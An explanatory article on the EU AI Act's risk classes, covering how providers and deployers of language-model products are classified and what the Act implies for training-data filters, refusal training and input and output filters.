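# The EU AI Act's risk classes and what they require of language model filters

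## What does the AI Act regulate, and what does it mean to filter a language model?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. It also applies to companies elsewhere if they sell AI in the EU or if their systems' output is used there. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended it.

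Most of the Act's duties depend on what an AI system is for. The Act sets heavy duties for a program that ranks job applicants and almost none for one that suggests recipes. Yet both may use the same language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt). This makes filtering awkward for the Act to address, because developers filter language models at several stages, and at the earliest nobody knows yet what the model will be used for.

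### A product-safety law

The Act's drafters took most of its regulatory methods from EU rules on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains these rules, which are known as the New Legislative Framework. A law sets "essential requirements" for a kind of product. Before selling the product, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the product and its safety procedures and documents meet the requirements. Sometimes an outside body carries out the check. The maker then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU, while national market surveillance authorities supervise products already on sale. The law sets the requirements in general terms, and private standards bodies write the technical detail. If a maker follows an officially published standard, the product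 is presumed to comply.

Only high-risk systems go through this whole procedure under the AI Act. The Act also bans a short list of practices, requires transparency for some systems, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest almost unregulated.

Product-safety law suits products with a known use. As Kaminski and Selbst point out, the core of the Act is written on the assumption that one party develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still drafting the Act, and they responded with separate rules for "general-purpose" AI that do not follow the product-safety pattern.

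The Act's definition of risk creates a second tension, which bears on bias. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and it covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Kaminski and Selbst argue that such a measure can work well for physical injury but badly for human rights. An engineer can estimate how often a lift door will fail, for example, but it is much harder to quantify how bad it is that a ranking tool passes over older applicants. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the law a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions.

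### The model company, the software firm and the employer

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm uses the model to build a hiring tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. The Act gives each company a different role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, contains the definitions, nearly all of them in Article 3.

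The model company sells a *general-purpose AI model*, which is a model with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems. This definition applies however the model reaches the market. The company is the model's *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or for free.

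An *AI system* is a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. A model alone is not yet an AI system. According to Recital 97, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it becomes one when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and they guide the courts in reading its articles. A model company that runs its own chat assistant is therefore also the provider of a system. Because the assistant can serve many purposes, it is a *general-purpose AI system*.

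The software firm did not train a model, but it is still a provider because it sells an AI system under its own name. Under the Act, such a firm is a *downstream provider*. The firm also largely determines how the law will treat its tool by setting the tool's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A tool sold for ranking applicants is high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

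The supermarket chain is a *deployer* because it uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Someone who polishes a CV at home with a chatbot is not a deployer. If the chain had built the ranking tool itself, it would be both provider and deployer, since putting a system into service for one's own use also makes one a provider. The applicants are "affected persons". They have no duties, and the other three parties' duties are supposed to protect them.

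The same roles apply to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will typically count as an AI system because it usually has an interface.

It matters for filtering that the software firm in this chain is responsible for a tool whose main component someone else made from data the firm has never handled. The European Commission cites this as a reason to regulate models themselves, because model providers must understand their models well enough for downstream providers to build on them and meet their own obligations.

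### Where a language model can be filtered

Filtering, in the broad sense, is any step that keeps certain text out of a model or its answers. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus lists the usual steps: data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output controls, content classification and filtering, and restrictions on use. The European Parliament and Council wrote the list for a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but developers of language models use the same techniques.

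The earliest point at which a company can filter a language model is the training data. A model learns from an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. Before training, the model company can run a *training-data filter* over the collection. The filter may be a simple rule, such as a list of forbidden words or websites, or a classifier, a smaller program that scores each document for, say, sexual or violent content. The company removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Training on the remaining documents then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Only the model company controls this step, and it makes one choice for every later use. The firm with the hiring tool receives the same weights as a firm that wants to detect hate speech, although the second firm may badly need a model trained on plenty of hate speech. A customer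 with the right access can train the model further on its own documents (fine-tuning) and partly fill the gaps left by the filter. Removing the filter's effect entirely would require training a new model, which is very expensive at this scale.

The next step is refusal training, in which the company trains the model further on sample requests and suitable replies until it declines certain requests. This too changes the weights, so every customer starts from the same default. Refusal training is less rigid than a data filter, though. The company can train the model to relax or tighten its refusals according to an application's instructions, and it can offer versions with different refusals without starting from scratch. If the company publishes the weights for download, anyone with modest technical skill can retrain the model to refuse less.

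An *input filter* is a rule or classifier, separate from the model, that checks each prompt before the model receives it. It can block the prompt, remove part of it or send it to a person. An *output filter* does the same with the answer before the user receives it. Neither filter changes the model's weights, so an operator can update the filters in an afternoon and use different ones for different products. A homework helper for children might block anything violent, while a content moderation tool has to let abusive text through so that moderators can assess it.

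Whoever runs the servers controls the input and output filters. When customers reach the model through the model company's interface, the company can impose a filter on all of them or vary it by customer, and the software firm can add its own on top. When customers download the weights and run the model themselves, they decide whether to use any filter. Recital 12 takes this into account, suggesting that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a platform or web interface, could follow up cases of misuse. It also makes the corrective measures required of providers depend on how they released the system, with open-source releases as the example.

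Finally, some rules apply to only one application, and these can vary as much as the applications do. The software firm can add instructions to every prompt, restrict the tool to a single task, or force each answer into a fixed format, such as a score from 1 to 10 with reasons tied to the job description. It can also delete names and photographs from CVs before the model processes them. Depending on the product, the employer may have its own settings.

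A law that bases the strictness of filtering on how a system is used can thus act fairly directly on prompts, outputs and application rules. It has much less influence over training data, because a single decision about that data affects both the recipe program and the hiring tool.

### Harmful content and unequal treatment

People often speak of filtering a model "for bias" without separating bias in general from the biases the Act covers. *Bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people. The Act's rules concern only biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

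Suppose that 100 women and 100 men with equally good CVs apply, and the hiring tool recommends 40 of the men and 25 of the women. Each of its 200 answers is a score with two polite sentences of explanation, so an output filter would pass them all. The fault shows up only when someone compares the groups, or swaps the name on a CV and finds that the score changes. Conversely, a model that insulted every group equally often would have an obvious content problem but no bias on this measure.

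The remedies therefore differ. A content filter checks one text at a time and removes it or lets it through. Correcting bias requires measuring results across many cases and then changing whatever causes the gap, such as the balance of the training data, the instructions, or the score an applicant needs to make the shortlist. If the software firm set its output filter to withhold any answer that mentions pregnancy, the explanations would look less biased, but the ranking could stay unchanged.

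Measuring bias also requires information that a content filter does not need. To find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups equally, one generally has to know or estimate who belongs to which group, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus addresses this in Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article also extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, without obliging them to look for bias.

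Filtering content and reducing bias are easy to confuse because they can happen at the same point and with the same tools. A company that deletes racist forum posts from its training data is filtering content, and it probably hopes the model's answers will be less biased as a result, but it would have to test the model to find out whether they are.

### When the duties apply

The Act's duties start on different dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, lists these dates as follows.

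| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking |
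| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates were set by the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Annex III duties by sixteen months from 2 August 2026 and the product-related duties by twelve months from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Some secondary accounts give other dates.

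The delay came mainly because the standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that will supervise the rules. The lawmakers concluded that, without standards, the cost to companies of complying by the original date would far outweigh the benefit of keeping it.

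In December 2026, the model company in the example already has duties, and every party must respect the bans, including the new ones, which the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced on 2 December. The software firm's high-risk duties are still a year away. They may take longer to reach its present product, because a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under them only once its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

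## How does the Act sort uses into risk classes?

A provider determines its own system's risk class before the system goes on sale by answering a series of questions, mainly about the system's intended purpose. The first question is whether the Act bans the use. A market surveillance authority can check the provider's classification and disagree.

The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, three and a half months after the deadline in the Act. The draft shows how the Commission interprets the Act and contains many worked examples. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

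### The questions in order

The provider first checks Article 5, which bans nine practices by the European Commission's count. The eight original bans cover:

- manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities with the same likely result
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
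- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with some exceptions

The Digital Omnibus added the ninth ban, on certain sexual imagery. If a practice meets all the conditions of a ban, the procedure ends there, and nobody may sell or use the system for that practice.

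Under the product route in Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to check the product before sale. The Commission's standard example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Digital Omnibus added that a component that only assists users or adds convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A language model that tells lift passengers which floor the café is on would therefore not be high-risk.

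Language model applications are more likely to become high-risk through Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area lists specific uses, and a system can be high-risk under the annex only if its intended purpose includes one of them. For example, the lists include software that monitors exams for cheating but not software that checks homework for plagiarism, and tools that score the creditworthiness of individuals but not those that score only companies.

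Whether a person makes the final decision does not affect a system's classification at this point. The European Commission reasons that every high-risk system must have human oversight, so adding it cannot take a system out of the high-risk class.

A system with a listed use can still escape through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

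- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for a later assessment, such as indexing documents.

The Commission calls this exception a "filter", but the term does not refer to filtering text. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. A system that sorts documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because that label is a judgement. A provider also cannot split a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one, since the Commission would assess the combination as a single system.

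A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exception. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do well in a job is. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy. The tool could qualify for the exception as a pattern detector, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

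A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules, it can fine the provider.

If Article 5 does not prohibit the system, the provider next checks the transparency rules in Article 50. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the Digital Omnibus did not defer the duty to disclose AI interactions. For certain generators that were already on the market, the marking rule applied only from 2 December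 2026, according to the European Parliament.

These transparency duties can also apply to high-risk systems. The Commission's high-risk examples include a system that scores applicants' answers in an online assessment. The provider would have to meet all the high-risk requirements and, if the system talks to applicants through an avatar, also make sure they know the avatar is a machine. The pyramid on the European Commission's website, which stacks unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, is therefore a simplification. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels, leaving out "limited risk" because legal scholars have argued that it is not a separate level.

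Any system that is still left over is minimal-risk.

### Duties and fines

Article 99 of the Act sets the fines in the table. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small and medium-sized companies.

| Risk class | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Do not sell or use the system for the banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
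| High-risk | Manage risks, govern data, document and log, allow human oversight, ensure accuracy and security, assess conformity, register | €15 million or 3% |
| Subject to transparency duties | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark or disclose generated content | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal-risk | None specific to the class; voluntary codes of conduct | None specific to the class |

Article 4 applies even to systems in the last row. It requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

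The high-risk duties are by far the heaviest. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale. In every Annex III area except biometrics, however, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside check beforehand, so the firm with the hiring tool would assess its own product.

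Deployers have fewer obligations. They must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

Providers have a financial reason to stay out of the high-risk class. The Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs per system for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

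### One language model in five uses

Suppose five firms each build a product on the same language model, with the same weights.

A product that ranks CVs for employers is high-risk because point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because the product evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling. The employer may ignore the ranking, but in the European Commission's reading it is enough that the output appreciably influences the decision. A tool that reads a CV and a job advert and advises only the candidate on improving the CV is not high-risk, even though the model may be making much the same comparison.

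The exam-marking product falls under point 3(b), on systems intended to "evaluate learning outcomes". The Commission treats such a system as high-risk if its marks count towards a grade or qualification, including intermediate grades that contribute to the final one. A tutoring program that only corrects practice exercises is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also writes progress reports that teachers use for end-of-term grades. A program that only averages marks teachers have already given is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

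Annex III doesn't cover a shop's chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns, but the transparency duties in Article 50 apply because the chatbot is intended to "interact directly with natural persons". The shop might also want the system to recognise angry customers. The Act's definition of "emotion recognition" requires biometric data, so a system that judges anger only from the words a customer types probably falls outside it. A caller's voice and the rhythm of someone's typing are biometric data, and using either to judge anger makes the system high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III.

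The translation product turns a letter from Polish into French. No ban or entry in Annex III covers translation as such, and the user knows that a machine is translating. The rule on marking generated text exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. A faithful translation probably qualifies, which would make the product minimal-risk.

The last product tidies job applications by converting them to one file format and putting education, experience and skills under standard headings. It processes the same CVs as the ranking tool, and its use also falls within point 4(a). But it does not evaluate applicants, and the European Commission gives nearly identical examples of exempt systems in its draft. The Commission calls one of them a "narrow procedural task" but cites the letter for preparatory tasks, which leads to the same exemption. The provider still has to document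 and register the exemption. It would lose the exemption by adding a score for how well each applicant fits the job, or by selling the tidying step as part of a ranking system.

This last case is less clearly exempt when the tool is a language model. A conventional file converter can do little more than change a CV's format, but a language model used to shorten and standardise CVs also leaves some of their content out. If it regularly dropped voluntary work or certain foreign qualifications, it would affect who gets an interview without scoring anyone. A provider relying on the exemption should therefore probably compare the tidied applications with the originals.

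### Probability, severity and fundamental rights

Classifying these five products didn't require calculating a risk. Yet the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which seems to call for a calculation. This definition matters when the Commission considers changing Annex III and when providers of high-risk systems manage their risks. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines, and they examine how it might be done.

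The obvious formula is the expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The probability of harm depends on what counts as an event. Suppose a hiring tool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant because of their ethnic origin. If 5,000 people apply in a year and the errors are independent, the chance that the tool wrongly rejects at least one of them for this reason is above 99%. Both figures are correct, so a provider who wants to report a low probability can use the figure for a single applicant.

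Some probabilities are also very hard to measure because the harm is rare, has never happened, or appears only long after the system is used. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies, rather than starting from a prior estimate, would assign a probability of zero to a harm that nobody has recorded.

Severity is even harder to measure for harms to fundamental rights, as Kaminski and Selbst warned. Someone whose data a company has misused, for example, may have lost only some control over their own life. People also disagree about how bad the same interference is, and there is no natural unit for measuring it. Courts sometimes put a price on a violation, and an EU court once ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to another country. It is hard to imagine setting similar amounts for violations of freedom of expression or the rule of law.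 Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences by seriousness instead, as courts already do when they decide which of two rights should prevail. However, a ranking doesn't establish how many small harms equal a large one.

Multiplying severity by probability can give strange results, even when both figures are good. A harm with severity 1,000,000 and a probability of one in a million has an expected risk of 1, the same as a harm with severity 2 that happens half the time, though few people would want a regulator to treat them alike.

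Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly follows a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first sorts systems by how serious the possible harm is and considers probability only for those above some threshold. They point out that Article 5 bans live biometric identification by police because of what it does to people's rights, without requiring an estimate of how often harm will occur. Annex III likewise contains only uses with potentially severe effects. In their account, probability becomes relevant afterwards, when a provider uses Article 6(3) to show that a listed system poses no significant risk.

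Lawmakers also weigh a system's potential harm against its purpose, which explains why emotion recognition at work is generally illegal but only high-risk when it serves medical or safety reasons. They then weigh how much a rule would reduce risk against the burden it would place on companies and regulators. The paper cites Ebers (2025) for this second point.

This explains the bans and the list quite well, but it explains Article 6(3) less well. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive and rules out any separate assessment of a system's risk. A CV-ranking tool with an excellent safety record would remain high-risk, because ranking is neither procedural nor preparatory, and a format converter would be exempt without anyone estimating how likely it is to cause harm. If the Court of Justice agrees, the exception will depend on the type of task,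 and the probability of harm will matter little.

### A fixed list or a measurement?

One can object that such a scheme is not truly risk-based. A bakery that receives a dozen job applications a year and a supermarket chain that receives 100,000 are both using a high-risk system if they buy the same tool for ranking applicants, although the chain can do far more damage with it. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, on the other hand, seems to fall outside all eight areas of Annex III. Its provider has only transparency duties, however much the users depend on it, unless the chatbot manipulates users or exploits their vulnerability badly enough to be banned.

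Article 7 of the Act contains a finer test, with eleven criteria for judging the risk of a use. They include how widely people use the system, whether they can opt out of its results, how unequal the parties are and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. But the Commission uses these criteria when it considers amending the list of high-risk uses, not to classify individual products. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so making companion chatbots high-risk would probably take new legislation. Critics who want a more graduated system could draw on several scales for rating the severity of harm that Gasiola and colleagues mention, including one by Novelli and co-authors (2024).

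The main argument for a list is legal certainty. A software firm can usually tell from Annex III, before writing any code, whether its planned system will be high-risk. The answer is the same across the EU, and an authority does not have to prove that harm is likely before requiring the safeguards. If risk were measured case by case, each provider would have to estimate quantities that specialists cannot agree on how to define.

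A provider would also have an incentive to estimate its system's risks low. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for when companies choose whichever interpretation of risk puts their system in a lower class. For example, a provider that counts unobserved harms as impossible can reduce its official risk by collecting less data about how its system affects people. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make such a choice easier to spot. They see the danger wherever the Act leaves risk assessment to companies, including under Article 6(3).

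Risk hacking seems a stronger argument for the list than against it, because a provider has much less room to argue about whether its product ranks job applicants than about how likely the ranking is to harm someone. However, the class is a crude measure of danger. The Act partly corrects for this within the high-risk class by requiring providers to match their safeguards to the system's purpose and reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, so the bakery and the supermarket chain may need different precautions for the same tool. But if a harmful use is missing from the list, the Act does not require the provider to assess its risks.

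## Do the risk classes fit a model that has no fixed use?

The Act's risk classes apply only to AI systems, so a language model itself has no risk class. The CV-ranking tool, the exam marker and the shop's chatbot were fairly easy to classify because each had a provider who had decided what the product was for. A general-purpose AI system such as a chat assistant is harder to classify because its provider has left that decision to the user, or has decided that the assistant is for nearly everything.

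### How the Act came to have two sets of rules

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI. It distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk, as the European Parliament's research service recounts, and a system's intended purpose largely determined which rules applied. This suited most AI products on the market at the time. A program trained on loan records to score borrowers, for example, cannot do much else.

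By 2022 national governments were debating what to do about systems without a single purpose, and on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed on a position in the Council of the EU. The Council wanted to apply high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would adapt later, to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

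In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed duties for the makers of "foundation models", meaning large models that others can adapt to many tasks. These duties would apply regardless of how the models were used. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. They wanted codes of conduct for the models.

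In a compromise reached in December 2023, negotiators dropped the Council's special regime for general-purpose systems and gave general-purpose models their own chapter. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, and providers of the most capable models have more.

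The model inside a chat assistant falls under the model chapter however people use it, but the assistant as a whole still needs a risk class. The Act defines "general-purpose AI system" but has no special class for such systems, so the provider must ask what the product is intended for, just as the seller of a credit-scoring program must.

### A product advertised for any task

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as usable across many contexts and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. The whole system would then be high-risk. This would apply in particular where the system is capable of high-risk uses and they are reasonably foreseeable.

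The Commission would look at instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all these materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider has taken clear steps to exclude them. The firm warns that this "may set a high bar". Many providers advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to areas in Annex III.

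Suppose a model company sells its chat assistant to businesses as a helper "for every task in your company". Its terms of service forbid customers to evaluate job applicants with the assistant, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the assistant which of six applicants to interview. Under paragraph 12 the assistant is high-risk. Deleting the video might not be enough, because the slogan still covers every task and only the terms of service contain the limit. The company would have to repeat the limit in its advertising, instructions and contracts. It would probably have to do the same for exam marking, credit scoring and any other listed use the assistant could plausibly perform.

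For elections, the European Commission also considers how the assistant behaves. Annex III lists systems intended to influence how people vote, and the Commission would not count a general-purpose system among them if it has sufficient safeguards against such use. Its examples include a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice and one that gives only neutral, factual information about elections, such as where to vote and how to register. A provider can produce this behaviour with refusal training or an output filter. The Act does not directly require a filter here, but a filter can help keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, which gives the provider a financial reason to install one.

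It would be harder to do the same for hiring. A request for voting advice is usually recognisable from its text alone, but a prompt with one CV and one job advert might come from an employer, which would be a high-risk use, or from a job-seeker who wants to improve the CV, which would not. A filter strict enough to stop the employer would also stop the job-seeker. Someone who pastes in thirty CVs and asks for the best five is easier to identify, so refusals could cover the most obvious cases. But the Commission describes no such safeguard among its hiring examples, and a provider can't be sure that refusals would make up for careless advertising.

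Paragraph 12 also faces legal objections. It treats a use being foreseeable as a reason to conclude that it is intended, but the same European Commission draft distinguishes a system's intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. A provider that has never mentioned hiring could reply that nothing in its own materials specifies such a use.

The Act's history supports this reply to some extent. The Council's 2022 text would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems because of what people might do with them, but lawmakers dropped that approach. A strict reading of paragraph 12 would bring much of it back through non-binding guidelines.

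The best defence of the paragraph is that "every task" includes hiring. A company that attracts customers by promising "every task" should not be able to disown the tasks that carry legal duties. Lawmakers also count promotional material as evidence of a system's purpose, so the Commission has a firm basis for looking beyond the terms of service. This defence is persuasive for the company with the video, but less so for a company that calls its product a general assistant and gives only harmless examples.

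If the assistant is high-risk, its provider must assess risks and test performance for uses as different as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Few providers would do this for a general product when they could rewrite their advertising instead, so the paragraph would probably change how companies describe their assistants more than how they build them.

The Commission may still change or drop paragraph 12, since it does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's help desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, by the law firm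 Slaughter and May, reports no formal timeline, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules apply.

### An agent made of linked components

Many AI agents have several components, each with a small task. A recruiting agent might have one component that collects CVs from an inbox, one that puts them under standard headings, one that compares them with the job advert, and one that books interviews with the best matches. The second and fourth components would probably be exempt if they were sold separately, since the European Commission gives both as examples of exempt systems.

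The agent's actions are not exempt in combination. The Commission expressly extends its rule against splitting a system into exempt modules to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Here the interview bookings depend on the comparison, so the whole agent is high-risk. A component can stay outside the high-risk class if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision, such as a program that only emails applicants to confirm that their applications have arrived.

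The Commission applies the same reasoning to a system for judges who handle many similar cases. The system extracts the facts from each claim, finds earlier decisions on similar facts, and suggests passages for the judgment. A tool that only extracted and grouped the facts could be exempt as preparatory work, but the full system is high-risk.

This rule works best when one company has put the components together, because that company is then the provider of the combination. It works less well when a customer connects products from several vendors. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a 2026 paper by the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes such a case in a hospital. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and passes the score to two others, which advise on anaesthetic doses and set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor then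 releases an update that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. The other two may become less reliable, because their makers validated them on the old scores. The paper points out that the risk of the whole can therefore change without a substantial modification of any single system.

### When the user becomes the provider

A model company can limit its assistant's intended purpose, but customers may still use the assistant for something else. Article 25(1) determines who then has the provider's duties. The amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. A deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

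- puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" so that it becomes high-risk

Point (c), the rule on changing a system's purpose, expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Once this rule applies, the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

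In the simplest hiring case that CERRE discusses, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prewritten prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the assistant's purpose has changed, even though the assistant is technically the same.

An employer can arrive at much the same result without building anything. Say it licenses a general assistant for all its staff, from a provider that consistently excludes hiring from the permitted uses. At first the HR department only uses it to summarise CVs. Then a recruiter pastes in thirty CVs and asks for the best five. A few months later, everyone in the department uses the same standard prompt for every vacancy.

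It is unclear when this employer becomes a provider. CERRE considers the case uncertain even when staff use the assistant to compare candidates systematically but still rank them themselves. The European Commission's test of whether an output appreciably influences the decision settles part of the question. Asking for the five best applicants clearly meets that test. Displaying applicants' unaltered employment history may not, and a summary falls somewhere in between.

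The employer must also have changed the assistant's intended purpose, which normally depends on what the *provider* intends. Article 25(1) names deployers among those who can change it, and most deployers do not write instructions or advertisements for others. This weakens the argument that the recruiter is merely misusing the product. A sensible reading is that an employer changes the purpose when it decides, as an organisation, what the assistant is for. The standard prompt would be good evidence of such a decision, while one recruiter's experiment would be weak evidence.

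An employer's use of a language model might count as high-risk before anyone applies for the job. In the Commission's draft, a system that writes a job description from qualifications the recruiter has already chosen is exempt. If the system itself works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the post, it is high-risk, because the requirements affect who can get the job. Someone who asks a chat assistant to write an advert for a shift manager may well get a list of requirements too.

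CERRE describes a similar case at universities, where lecturers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand. It is again uncertain whether this support is close enough to the listed use of evaluating learning outcomes.

CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Its research series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, although the paper's views are the author's own. The concern is reasonable, because an employer that becomes a provider must carry out a conformity assessment and write technical documentation for a system whose model it has never examined. If the assistant's provider has excluded high-risk uses, the employer cannot demand that provider's help under Article 25(2).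 CERRE finds it unclear whether the separate duty on suppliers in Article 25(4) would secure that help.

A high threshold would also have a drawback. Applicants whom a recruiter ranks with an improvised prompt can suffer the same discrimination as applicants ranked by a commercial tool, and probably nobody has tested the prompt. If the employer did not count as a provider and the assistant were not high-risk, these applicants would lose the Act's high-risk protections in the cases where employers had been least careful.

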